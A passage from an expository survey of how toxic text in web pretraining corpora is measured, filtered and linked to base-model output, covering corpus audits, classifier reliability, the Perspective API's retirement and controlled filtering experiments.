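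The word list reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%, but the number of tokens fell by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. The discarded pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. This difference is expected if a single listed word is enough to remove a page, because a longer page is more likely to contain one.

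Much of what the list removed was not offensive. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and the largely sexual clusters held only 31% of the documents. Other clusters were about science, medicine, law or politics. The list was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of the discarded pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual.

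Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They advise against word blocklists altogether, partly because text can be hateful without containing a banned word. Their audit doesn't report how much toxic text stayed in C4, so it can't be used to judge whether C4 is cleaner than WebText.

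### Why the shares are hard to compare

The lowest figure comes from *Llama 2* (2023), which reports that about 0.2% of the English documents in the model's pretraining corpus scored 0.5 or above for toxicity, based on a random 10% sample. Meta had not filtered the corpus for toxic text. The reported rate is ten to twenty times lower than the rates for the two corpora that Gehman and colleagues audited, but this does not show that Meta's corpus was that much cleaner.

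| Corpus | Source | What each score covers | Counts as toxic or hateful if | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | Gehman and colleagues | document | Perspective score is 0.5 or more | 2.1% |
| WebText | Gehman and colleagues | document | Perspective score is 0.5 or more | 4.3% |
| BooksCorpus | Gehman and colleagues | sentence | Perspective score is 0.5 or more | 9.1% |
| Common Crawl | Luccioni and Viviano | page | HateSonar flags it | 4.02% |
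| Common Crawl | Luccioni and Viviano | page | DELIMIT flags it | 5.24% |
| Common Crawl | Luccioni and Viviano | page | it has three or more listed phrases | 6.38% |
| Llama 2's English text | *Llama 2* | document, as an average over lines | HateBERT score is 0.5 or more | 0.2% |

The measured amount of toxic text depends heavily on the unit of text. Meta scored each line separately and gave the document the average. If a page has 40 lines, four of them abusive with a score of 0.95 and the rest harmless with a score of 0.02, the average is 0.11, and Meta's method would not count the page as toxic. About half the lines would have to be abusive for the average to reach 0.5. An audit that counted toxic lines would report that 10% of the text is toxic, and a rule that flags pages for a single bad word would probably count the whole page.

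The classifiers also measure different things. Perspective's toxicity score measures rudeness. Meta used HateBERT, which it had tuned on ToxiGen, a set of statements that GPT-3 wrote about social groups. A page of swearing at a referee would probably score high on Perspective and low on HateBERT. Even within Perspective, the choice of attribute can change which corpus looks worse. WebText has twice OpenWebText's share of toxic documents, but Perspective marks a larger share of OpenWebText's documents as threats (5.5% against 4.2%) and as attacks on identity (5.5% against 5.0%). Classifiers also make systematic errors, for example with African American English.

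The cutoff matters just as much. The share of flagged pages was 6.38% when Luccioni and Viviano required three phrases from their hate list, 17.78% when they required one, and 1.16% when they required ten. *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) describes a Chinese corpus in which 97.41% of texts have a toxicity score of 0.0. After reading samples, its makers counted a text as toxic only if it scored above 0.99, a far stricter cutoff than the usual 0.5.

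Comparisons within a single audit are more reliable than comparisons across audits because the method stays the same. Together, the audits show only that classifiers usually flag a few percent of web pages or less, and that no corpus described here was free of toxic text.

### What developers filtered in 2025 and 2026

Developers now report several kinds of filter, many of which do not specifically target toxic text. The kind that takes the least computation uses only a page's address. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes blocking 4.6 million domains and scoring addresses for suspicious words. The dataset's developers deliberately avoided judging the content of pages because they worried that classifiers would remove too much text from minorities. They also cited the C4 audit as evidence that word lists remove legal and medical text.

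For its open model Olmo 3, AI2 reused RefinedWeb's list of words banned from web addresses, along with one from the FineWeb corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this filtering removed roughly 1% of an initial pool of 252.6 billion documents. Later steps, including an English-language filter, left only about 15% of the pool, so address filtering accounts for very little of the total reduction. It also can't catch abuse on respectable sites, such as insults in the comments under a recipe.

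Developers still use word lists, but less strictly. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a small German-first model whose developers used German and English versions of the list used for C4. They removed a text only if its proportion of profane words exceeded a limit, so one listed word in a long medical article would no longer exclude it. They also blocked web addresses on the UT1 list, which is mostly used to control internet access in schools. The list's adult section had about 3.7 million entries when OSCAR's developers used it for their corpus, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022).

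Among the recent reports, *Apertus* (2025), which covers an open Swiss model, describes the most explicit toxicity filter. The model's developers trained a separate classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each. Removing a fixed share works even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities, as long as they rank documents correctly. But the filter removes the same share however much of the text is toxic. Even with a perfect classifier, it would discard four harmless Dutch pages for every toxic one if 1% of the Dutch pages were toxic, and would leave half of the toxic pages in if 10% were.

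The labels used to train these classifiers are broad. Most came from *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), which used a language model, Llama 3.1, to rate texts from 0 to 3 on four kinds of bias and on violence and abuse. Only 0–3% of texts received the top rating on any of these five dimensions, and the model tended to react to any description of a violent event. Because toxic examples were scarce, the Apertus developers counted every text with a total score above 0 as toxic. Their classifiers may therefore have learned to flag some old newspaper reports of violence along with real abuse.

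The 5% also applies to only part of the corpus, because the developers exempted code, mathematics and two collections of educational web pages, which they regarded as already filtered. The English web text in the first stage of training came from one of those collections. The corpus has text in 1,811 languages, and *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), which describes a search index of Apertus's training data, confirms that the filter did not apply to text in low-resource languages.

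Other developers select their training text for quality. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for the web text collected for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The English part of the pool began at 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 47.0 trillion, filtering by rules based on simple features of the text left 14.9 trillion, and filtering with a quality classifier left 6.7 trillion. To build the classifier, Reflection had a language model judge several hundred thousand documents and trained a smaller model on those judgments.

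None of these figures measures how much toxic text the process removed. A filter that discards 93% of the English tokens very likely removes a lot of abuse along with the spam. But it could also raise the toxic share of what remains, if it removes fluent hate speech at a lower rate than badly written harmless pages. Luccioni and Viviano's results with predictability suggest this is a real possibility, although Beam's classifier is a different and probably much better measure of quality.

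Meta chose not to filter Llama 2's training text for toxicity. *Llama 2* gives three reasons: the model should remain useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, heavy filtering can accidentally remove demographic groups from the data, and safety tuning needs fewer examples when the data is unfiltered. Testing the last claim requires experiments, because an audit of the data can't show how a model responds to tuning.

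Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, propose rewriting toxic passages instead of deleting them. A language model paraphrases the passage while a second, small model trained on toxic text indicates which words to avoid. The program then picks a version that scores low for toxicity and stays close to the original meaning. This could avoid the losses seen in C4. So far they have tried it on a collection of hate speech and used the result to fine-tune existing models, a much smaller job than cleaning a pretraining corpus.

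Filters that score toxicity have no standard cutoff. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports tests of five Perspective cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.95. Filters will also lack a common classifier once the Perspective API closes. Some developers already have substitutes. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes one that was designed to match Perspective and checked against Perspective's scores on 50,000 Common Crawl documents. A close imitation will presumably share many of Perspective's errors.

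These reports come from developers who publish their methods, so they may not be typical. In its survey of other companies' practices, *Dolma* (2024) says of Anthropic's Claude that "we know next to nothing about the pretraining data".

### From exposure to output

An audit shows that a model's training text included toxic passages. Even a small share can amount to a lot of text. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, so if 0.2% of its training documents were toxic and they were of average length, they would contain about 4 billion tokens.

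The share of toxic text in the corpus can also differ from the share in training, because developers repeat some sources and use only part of others. Beam went through its English web text 1.5 times on average, and Reflection weighted documents by quality. An audit that counts each document once does not account for these differences.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model continues a particular prompt with toxic text depends on where toxic text occurs in the training data as well as on its overall share. Insults that appeared only as quotations in court judgments would affect far fewer prompts than the same number of insults spread across ordinary forum threads.

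It is harder still to show that some part of the training text caused a given output. Dodge and colleagues asked UnifiedQA, a model built on T5, which was trained on C4, 294,000 questions that each required a choice between two ethnic groups. The model tended to favour "Jewish" and disfavour "Arab". Of the positive or negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The two findings are consistent, but Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link. UnifiedQA was also trained further on other data, which could have contributed to the bias.

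Even if a search finds no toxic text in the training data, a model might combine several innocuous passages into something undesirable, as Luccioni and Viviano point out. A search index like the one for Apertus can show that an insult appears word for word in the training text, but a common insult will appear on thousands of pages, and the model might have produced it without any particular one of them. The direct test of whether those pages led the model to produce the insult is to train the same model again without them.

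## What base models write when sampled, and how far the scores can be trusted

To compare a model trained with toxic pages to one trained without them, researchers need to measure how often each writes toxic text. Later tests mostly reuse the prompts and the two measures that Gehman and colleagues introduced in 2020.

### Samples without a prompt

Gehman and colleagues compared GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL, using CTRL in two settings. GPT-1, with 117 million parameters, was trained on books, and GPT-2, with 124 million, on web pages linked on Reddit. GPT-3, with 175 billion, was trained on Common Crawl, books, Wikipedia and an expanded version of GPT-2's corpus. CTRL's developers began every training text with a control code, a reserved token that identifies the text's source. A user can then request text in the style of web pages or Wikipedia by starting with the right code.

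In the simplest test, the researchers gave each model only a start-of-text marker (for CTRL, the control code) and drew 10,000 samples of up to 20 tokens. They then estimated the highest toxicity score to expect in smaller batches. This expected maximum exceeded 0.5 in batches of 100 for all five models, and exceeded 0.9 in batches of 1,000 for most of them.

A larger batch can only raise the maximum, so the useful comparison is how fast it rises for each model. It rose fastest for GPT-1, which is consistent with the high share of toxic text in the books it was trained on. GPT-3 behaved much like GPT-2 despite having over a thousand times as many parameters, perhaps because OpenAI designed its training text to resemble GPT-2's. CTRL with the Wikipedia code scored clearly lower than the other models.

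### The rate per sample

With 25 unprompted samples, GPT-2's toxicity probability was 0.33. All the samples start from the same marker and the draws are independent, so each has the same chance q of scoring 0.5 or more:

1 − (1 − q)^25 = 0.33

q = 1 − 0.67^(1/25) ≈ 0.016

About 1.6% of GPT-2's unprompted samples were toxic, compared with 4.3% of the documents in its training corpus. GPT-2 therefore at first appears much less toxic than its training text, although an ideal predictor would produce toxic text at the same rate as the corpus.

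The two percentages count different things, however. One is a share of whole documents and the other a share of 20-token snippets, roughly 15 words each. Most toxic documents contain plenty of harmless sentences, so a snippet from a toxic document will often score low. Suppose that a third of the snippets in toxic documents are toxic, and one in 500 elsewhere. The share of toxic snippets in the whole corpus is then

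0.043 × 0.333 + 0.957 × 0.002 ≈ 0.016

which is the rate observed for GPT-2. These two inputs are invented, but they show that the figures are compatible with a model that copies its training frequencies exactly.

Unprompted samples from GPT-2 also imitate the opening of a web page, often a headline or a byline, because the model's start marker separates documents in training. Abuse in the comments at the bottom of a page would rarely affect these samples. A fair comparison with the training data would score the first 20 tokens of each training document with the same version of the classifier.

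According to Hartmann and colleagues, the Perspective API scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its published documentation. If the limit already applied in 2020, the 4.3% figure for documents covers only about the first paragraph of each page, which is still several times longer than a 20-token sample.

A second model has a different ratio of toxicity in its samples to toxicity in its training data. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, the Common Crawl corpus filtered with a word list. Their paper, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, reports that 0.6% of C4's documents have a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The model's unprompted toxicity probability was 0.16, which works out at 0.7% per sample.

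| Model | Toxic documents in training corpus | Toxicity probability, 25 unprompted samples | Implied rate per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 4.3% | 0.33 | 1.6% |
| GPT-2, 355 million parameters | 4.3% | 0.45 | 2.4% |
| C4 model, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.6% | 0.16 | 0.7% |

The model with the cleaner corpus writes less toxic text, which Welbl and colleagues read as a sign that toxic training text raises toxic output. The relation is far from proportional, though, because the share of toxic documents differs sevenfold between the two corpora, while the smaller GPT-2 produces toxic samples little more than twice as often as the C4 model. The larger GPT-2 also produced toxic samples about 50% more often than the smaller one, despite having the same training text. Gehman and colleagues describe the effect of size as minor, which is true of the prompted results but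 seems to understate this difference. The share of toxic text in a corpus is evidently a poor predictor of a particular model's rate.

### Samples with a prompt

People rarely use a model without a prompt, so the main test prompted models with the first halves of 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText. Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from the corpus and took 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, because a random selection would have included few toxic ones. They scored the first halves separately, which gave 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones, averaging about 12 tokens.

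| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, web code | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia code | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

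At least one of GPT-3's 25 continuations was toxic for half of the non-toxic prompts and 87% of the toxic ones. If every prompt in each group carried the same risk, 2.7% of continuations would be toxic after non-toxic prompts and 7.8% after toxic prompts. The true averages are at least this high, because risk varies between prompts and a prompt with many toxic continuations counts the same as a prompt with one.

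Some later tests directly report the share of continuations that are toxic. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark known as HELM, calls this share the toxic fraction and bases it on five continuations per prompt. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, had a toxic fraction of about 9% on HELM's selection from the same prompts.

The 0.50 for non-toxic prompts is a fair description of the test set but overstates the risk from ordinary web sentences, because these prompts aren't typical. Half of the selected sentences, about 50,000, were toxic as a whole, while fewer than 22,000 of the prompts were. So at least 27,000 of the non-toxic prompts, or 35%, are the harmless first half of a sentence that scored as toxic. The insult in such a sentence usually comes in the second half. A good predictor should pick up some of the clues that an insult is coming, and would then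 write toxic text more often than after a random harmless phrase.

For 1,225 prompts, each of the five models produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or higher. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a set phrase such as "full of". An opening quotation mark signals speech, and quoted speech in news stories and novels is often angry.

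CTRL with the Wikipedia code produced mild text without a prompt, but with one it was nearly as toxic as the other models (0.44 against 0.50 after non-toxic prompts). Gehman and colleagues call this surprising for a model "trained on just Wikipedia", but their own description of the set-up shows that they used the ordinary CTRL model, which was also trained on OpenWebText and books. The control code only steered it toward an encyclopedic style.

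The Wikipedia code and the prompt are both evidence about what kind of document CTRL is continuing, and a dozen words from a Reddit-linked page are stronger evidence than one token, which makes the result much less surprising. A rude web sentence after a Wikipedia code would also have been very rare in CTRL's training text, so training barely constrained how the model would respond to that combination. The test shows that a prompt can override a request for polite text, but not how a model trained only on Wikipedia would behave.

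### How closely continuations follow the prompt

Google ran a similar test on GLaM, a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, and looked at the whole range of prompt scores instead of splitting them at 0.5. The researchers drew 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each of 10,000 of the same prompts. The toxicity of GLaM's continuations closely followed the toxicity of the prompts. In the original sentences, the second halves became slightly less toxic as the first halves became more toxic.

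The researchers interpreted this contrast as the prompt influencing the language model too strongly, for example by leading it to repeat phrases. Repetition plausibly explains part of the contrast. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was more likely to generate swearwords after prompts that contained more of them, although the correlation was modest (0.17).

But the human-written second halves are a poor comparison here because of how the sentences were selected. If a sentence in the toxic part of the collection has a clean first half, its second half almost has to contain the insult, whereas if the first half already contains one, the second can be anything. That alone can produce a slight negative relation between the toxicity of the two halves, as the GLaM researchers partly acknowledge. In text not selected by its total score, a rude beginning presumably makes a rude ending more likely,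 and a model that has learned this will tend to match the tone of its prompt. GLaM's behaviour is what the Bayes calculation predicts for an accurate model, so it needn't be a prediction error.

The more worrying result for developers was that even after prompts with low toxicity, at least one of the 25 continuations was very likely to count as toxic. The researchers say that one toxic suggestion in 100 would already be a serious problem for many applications. They also warn that sentences from pages linked on Reddit are probably unlike the text in other settings.

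### Newer models on the hardest prompts

Base models released since then still produce toxic text when given the prompts that led the first five to do so. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) proposes a way to reduce toxicity without retraining and reports baseline scores for four untreated models. The prompts came from the subset marked as challenging (1,199 prompts), AttaQ (adversarial questions) and BOLD (prompts for studying bias). Each model wrote three 20-token continuations per prompt.

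| Model | Challenging prompts | AttaQ | BOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) | 63.9% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 61.7% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 58.8% | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

The percentages are the shares of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. This resembles the toxicity probability, but the sampling was very different. Saglam and Kalogerias set the temperature to 0.1, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable token, so the three continuations of a prompt will often be almost identical. The toxic continuations were therefore not rare samples. For well over half of the challenging prompts, something close to Llama 3.1's most likely continuation was toxic.

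GPT-2 Large should be at a disadvantage here, because the challenging subset was defined partly by the failures of a smaller GPT-2. Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta released five years after GPT-2, had no such disadvantage and was still only about two percentage points better. On BOLD, the newer models did much better than GPT-2, with rates of 0.3% or less. Results from the four models on the three collections suggest that progress in pretraining has made toxic text rarer after ordinary prompts, but not much rarer after prompts that strongly elicit it.

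Qwen3-4B seems to be the exception, but it may not be a base model. Saglam and Kalogerias describe all four models as pretrained without safety alignment. However, the name Qwen3-4B normally refers to the post-trained version, and its developers publish the base model under a separate name. If the researchers used the post-trained version, that training may explain its low rates.

When part of the test was repeated with 25 continuations at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the rate on the challenging prompts rose from 64% to 99% for GPT-2 Large and from 30% to 64% for Qwen3-4B. The models were the same, so a difference of this size between two papers could easily come from their sampling settings.

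### Agreement between the classifier and human readers

All of these numbers depend on how the Perspective API scores toxicity. When Gehman and colleagues compared its scores with their own judgements, agreement was 88% on web documents and 80% on 100 texts written by GPT-2. The correlation also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65. With samples this small, the difference in agreement could be partly chance. But one would expect a drop, because Jigsaw trained the classifier on comments written by people, and a 20-token fragment from a small language model is often barely coherent.

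Saglam and Kalogerias cite the 88% figure to justify a cutoff of 0.5 for text written by models, but the 80% figure is the relevant one.

In a much larger check, Welbl and colleagues showed annotators a prompt with a model's continuation and asked whether the continuation added to the toxicity. A pool of 49 people rated 300 continuations from each version of the model, with at least three ratings per continuation. Because high scores are rare, the researchers included extra high-scoring texts and then weighted the ratings to compensate.

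For the ordinary C4 model, texts with higher Perspective scores were more likely to strike people as toxic. Across versions of the model that the researchers had detoxified in different ways, the average human rating mostly rose and fell with the average score. These results are good support for using the scores to compare base models or to detect a large improvement.

The annotators often disagreed with one another too. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance, was 0.49 for the ordinary model. When annotators disagree about a text, no classifier score can match all of their ratings.

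After strong detoxification, the scores became less trustworthy. People increasingly disagreed with the high scores that remained. Part of this is probably simple arithmetic. Imagine a classifier that catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

| Toxic share of the model's texts | Toxic texts flagged, as share of all texts | Harmless texts flagged, as share of all texts | Share of flags that are correct |
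|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 0.95% | 81% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.99% | 45% |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 1.0% | 14% |

The classifier has the same error rates in every row, but as the model improves, a larger share of its flags are false alarms. Below a certain score, further drops mostly reflect fewer false alarms. The same arithmetic applies to base models that rarely produce toxic text. If Perspective had these error rates, GPT-2's measured rate of 1.6% per unprompted sample would correspond to a true rate of about 0.8%. A check on 100 texts is far too small to tell whether the false alarm rate is 1% or 0.1%.

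Welbl and colleagues also found that the test's 20-token samples often give too little context to judge. Cutting text off at a fixed length can also shorten a harmless word into something that looks like a swearword, which the classifier then flags. When they reran the test with longer samples and removed unfinished sentences, their overall conclusions stayed the same. The classifier's scores tended to match people's judgements more closely on longer texts.

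Another difficulty is that the usual test scores the continuation without the prompt. If a prompt insults a group and the model adds "and their children are no better", the added words look fairly mild, though the whole sentence is clearly offensive. The annotators read the prompt too. The automatic measure presumably misses cases like this one, so some of its errors understate the problem.

### Scores that changed with the classifier

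Jigsaw retrained the Perspective API from time to time without always announcing it, and users could not keep an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the consequences by rescoring old texts.

Rescoring the unchanged text from 2020 in February 2023 reduced the number of prompts counted as toxic from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a drop of 46%, although the paper's text gives it as 49%. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or higher fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

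Continuations from the original five models also received lower scores when rescored. Researchers often rescored continuations but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts, which made models look better than if both had been scored with the same version. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated the prompt labels as well, measured toxicity rose again, especially after toxic prompts. This is probably because the prompts no longer labeled toxic had been among the mildest in the toxic group, so those that remained were more toxic on average.

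Comparisons between models also became less reliable. HELM kept the scores each model received when it joined the benchmark. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored texts, the benchmark was only about six months old, but the toxic fraction changed for 13 of its 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. The least toxic models moved little in the ranking.

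Papers on detoxification had the same problem when they copied older methods' scores from earlier publications. The published expected maximum toxicity of one method, UDDIA, was 0.332, but the same texts scored 0.236 a few months later. A new method tested at that point could have appeared to beat UDDIA by a wide margin without being any better.

For this reason, GPT-3's score of 0.50 from 2020 cannot be compared with a score from 2023 or 2026. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore every text in a comparison at the same time and to publish the date of scoring. Saglam and Kalogerias followed this advice and reran all their baselines, so the newer models in their table can be compared with GPT-2 Large.

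### Dialects, identity terms and other languages

Errors on particular kinds of text are harder to deal with because rescoring doesn't remove them. Hartmann and colleagues report that in Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition to find remedies, but later studies still found that Jigsaw's service flagged too much LGBTQ+ content and too many reclaimed slurs.

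Dialect has a similar effect. Gehman and colleagues estimated how likely each text was to be in African American English and compared this with its toxicity score. The correlation was 0.16 for the prompts, 0.21 for the original continuations, and between 0.12 and 0.15 for unprompted text from GPT-1, GPT-2 and CTRL. These correlations could come from a biased classifier, a real difference in the texts, or both. Other researchers have found that classifiers overrate toxicity in this dialect, so bias probably explains at least part of the correlation.

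These errors matter for base models because their continuations tend to share features of the prompt. GPT-2 mentioned minority identities more often when the prompt did. A harmless prompt about a gay couple can therefore lead to a harmless continuation that the classifier marks as toxic, which raises the model's toxicity score. A developer who trains the model to lower that score may then teach it to avoid the subject.

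The classifier also misses a lot of toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it overlooked implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge, and detected antisemitism only at a very basic level. On tweets by members of the US Congress, no cutoff matched human judgements of incivility well. The best F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.33. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023, *Critical Perspectives*) tested the version Jigsaw released in 2022 on a set of adversarial examples they had built, and found serious weaknesses in several of their categories of toxicity.

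Scores in different languages are not comparable. In one study cited by Hartmann and colleagues, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the equivalent English insult scored 0.97. In another study, German text scored higher than comparable text in other languages. A difference between a model's Hindi and German scores would therefore reflect the classifier more than the model.

False alarms raise a model's toxicity score and missed cases lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger for base models in general. HELM's developers still used Perspective, arguing that researchers had examined it thoroughly and that its limits were well known. They preferred this to a newer classifier with a better test score and unknown flaws. Their argument is reasonable for a broad ranking of models, but weaker when Perspective was also used to select the training text.

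Developers quite often remove pages that Perspective flags and then use Perspective to test the resulting model. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the test then misses the filter's errors. If Perspective wrongly flags a dialect as toxic, a model that never learned to write in that dialect will get a better score. For this reason, Welbl and colleagues screened their model's output with a separate classifier, although they filtered its training text with Perspective.

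### Replacements for the Perspective API

Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests for Perspective API access after February 2026 and will not help existing users move to another service. Once the API closes at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to follow the advice to rescore old and new texts together.

No single tool has replaced Perspective. The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, whose weights anyone can download and keep, so its scores need not change. In the 2026 test of four models, Saglam and Kalogerias found that Detoxify and Perspective gave the untreated models comparable toxicity levels. This agreement is reassuring but not independent confirmation, since Detoxify's developers trained it on data from public competitions run by Jigsaw, which built Perspective. Detoxify covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen and, according to its documentation, scores profanity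 as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent.

OpenAI offers a free moderation service that sorts text into thirteen categories. Hartmann and colleagues object that relying on it would recreate the old dependence, because OpenAI can change the underlying model at any time while keeping the service's name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are language models with downloadable weights that judge a text against a written policy. Users can define exactly what they mean by toxic and include the context. But two teams with differently worded policies are measuring different things, even if both call the result toxicity.

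Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier both has a clearly defined target and gives reproducible results. They recommend that researchers use human ratings where possible, together with an open classifier, and report the classifier's exact version. They also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that developers of a new classifier can check how much its scores differ from Perspective's.

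Old results remain usable to the extent that researchers kept the texts their models wrote. HELM published all of its models' outputs, so a new classifier can score them again under one definition of toxicity. If a paper reported only its scores, readers can't tell how much of the difference from a later model comes from the classifier.

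## Experiments that remove or add toxic text

GPT-2 and the C4 model differ in size and in most of their training text, so comparing their output can't isolate the effect of how much of that text is toxic. Researchers isolate it by training the same network with the same next-token objective and settings, and changing only the training text. If one version then writes more toxic text than another, by more than chance would explain, the training text caused the difference. These experiments don't vary the objective, so they can't rule it out as another cause.

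### Further training of GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues ran a version of this experiment that took less compute. They continued pretraining the finished GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents from OpenWebText, less than 2% of the number in its original corpus. One copy trained on documents from the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText, with an average toxicity score of 0.02. Another trained on some of the most toxic documents, with an average score of 0.59.

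| Toxicity probability, 25 continuations | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| After further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| After further training on toxic text | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Going by these figures, the share of unprompted samples that were toxic fell from 1.6% to 0.4% in one copy and rose to about 10% in the other, a large effect for so little text. Nearly every document the second copy was further trained on scored above 0.5, but only one in ten of its samples did, which is another sign that rates for whole documents and 20-token samples aren't comparable.

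The two copies were almost equally good at predicting web text. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how many equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between. The copy trained on non-toxic text had a perplexity of 18.57, compared with 18.53 for the one trained on toxic text and 18.04 for the original GPT-2. As the theory suggests, two models can have almost the same loss but behave very differently.

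The selected documents probably differ in subject as well as in toxicity. Pages with a score near zero are likely to include a lot of dry business and technical writing, and a model that writes more about those subjects will have fewer occasions for insults. A copy trained on random documents would show the effect of further training alone. Gehman and colleagues came closest to this with a copy trained on random documents with toxicity labels attached. Its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.44 when they asked for non-toxic text, so further training on ordinary web pages seems to do little to reduce toxicity.

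The cleaned copy still had a toxicity probability of 0.59 after toxic prompts. Gehman and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples are more salient and so harder to unlearn. A simpler explanation is that the non-toxic documents contain hardly any abuse, and so hardly any examples of a polite sentence following an abusive one. Further training on them would therefore have taught the model little about how to continue a toxic prompt politely.

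### Filtering the text before pretraining

A model never trained on toxic pages might behave differently from one trained on them and then on something else. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports on 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters, each pretrained from scratch on a different selection of text. For the toxicity experiments, the researchers took a version of C4 made without the word-list filter and removed every document that scored above a Perspective cutoff. They also tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared its average score with that of the model trained on all the documents.

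| Documents removed | Text left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0.0 |
| above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 |

The usual cutoff of 0.5 removed 24% of the text, far more than the few percent that audits usually find. That must be partly because this version of C4 still contained the pages that the word list removes, about a fifth of its tokens. High-toxicity documents were also 2.5 times as long as average.

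The models trained on the most heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples of it. The inverse filter produced the best recognition on every test set. This is a problem for developers who want a single model to write politely and to moderate a forum.

The researchers point out that the losses in question answering are harder to interpret because a stricter filter also leaves less text. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, and it evidently also matters which pages are removed. The score went up when the inverse filter removed 8% of the text, and it rose by 2.5 points when a mild quality filter removed 9%. However, the researchers trained each model only once because of the expense, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

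Filtering for quality made the models' output more toxic. The quality classifier favours pages that resemble Wikipedia and books, and books were the most profane and sexually explicit source the researchers examined. This supports the concern that selecting well-written text can raise the share of toxic text. But the models' output also became more toxic when the researchers removed the highest-quality pages, and a single quality score can't explain both results.

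They also removed whole sources from the Pile, a corpus of 22 collections. The score on non-toxic prompts from Gehman and colleagues' set was 45.4 for the full corpus. It fell to 43.5 without books and to 42.1 without OpenWeb, a collection of web pages. Each made up about 7% of the text. Without Wikipedia, only 2% of the text, the score rose to 49.4. Removing Common Crawl, more than a quarter of the text, left it almost unchanged at 46.2. These effects are small compared with those Gehman and colleagues found, as expected, because each of these models was still trained on plenty of toxic text from the remaining sources, whereas the GPT-2 copies were trained on text from the two extremes of the toxicity scale.

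The researchers recommend that developers prioritise recognising toxic text during pretraining and reduce toxic output by other means afterwards. This is sensible only if those means work at least as well on a model trained on toxic text as on one that was not.

### What detoxification costs minority dialects

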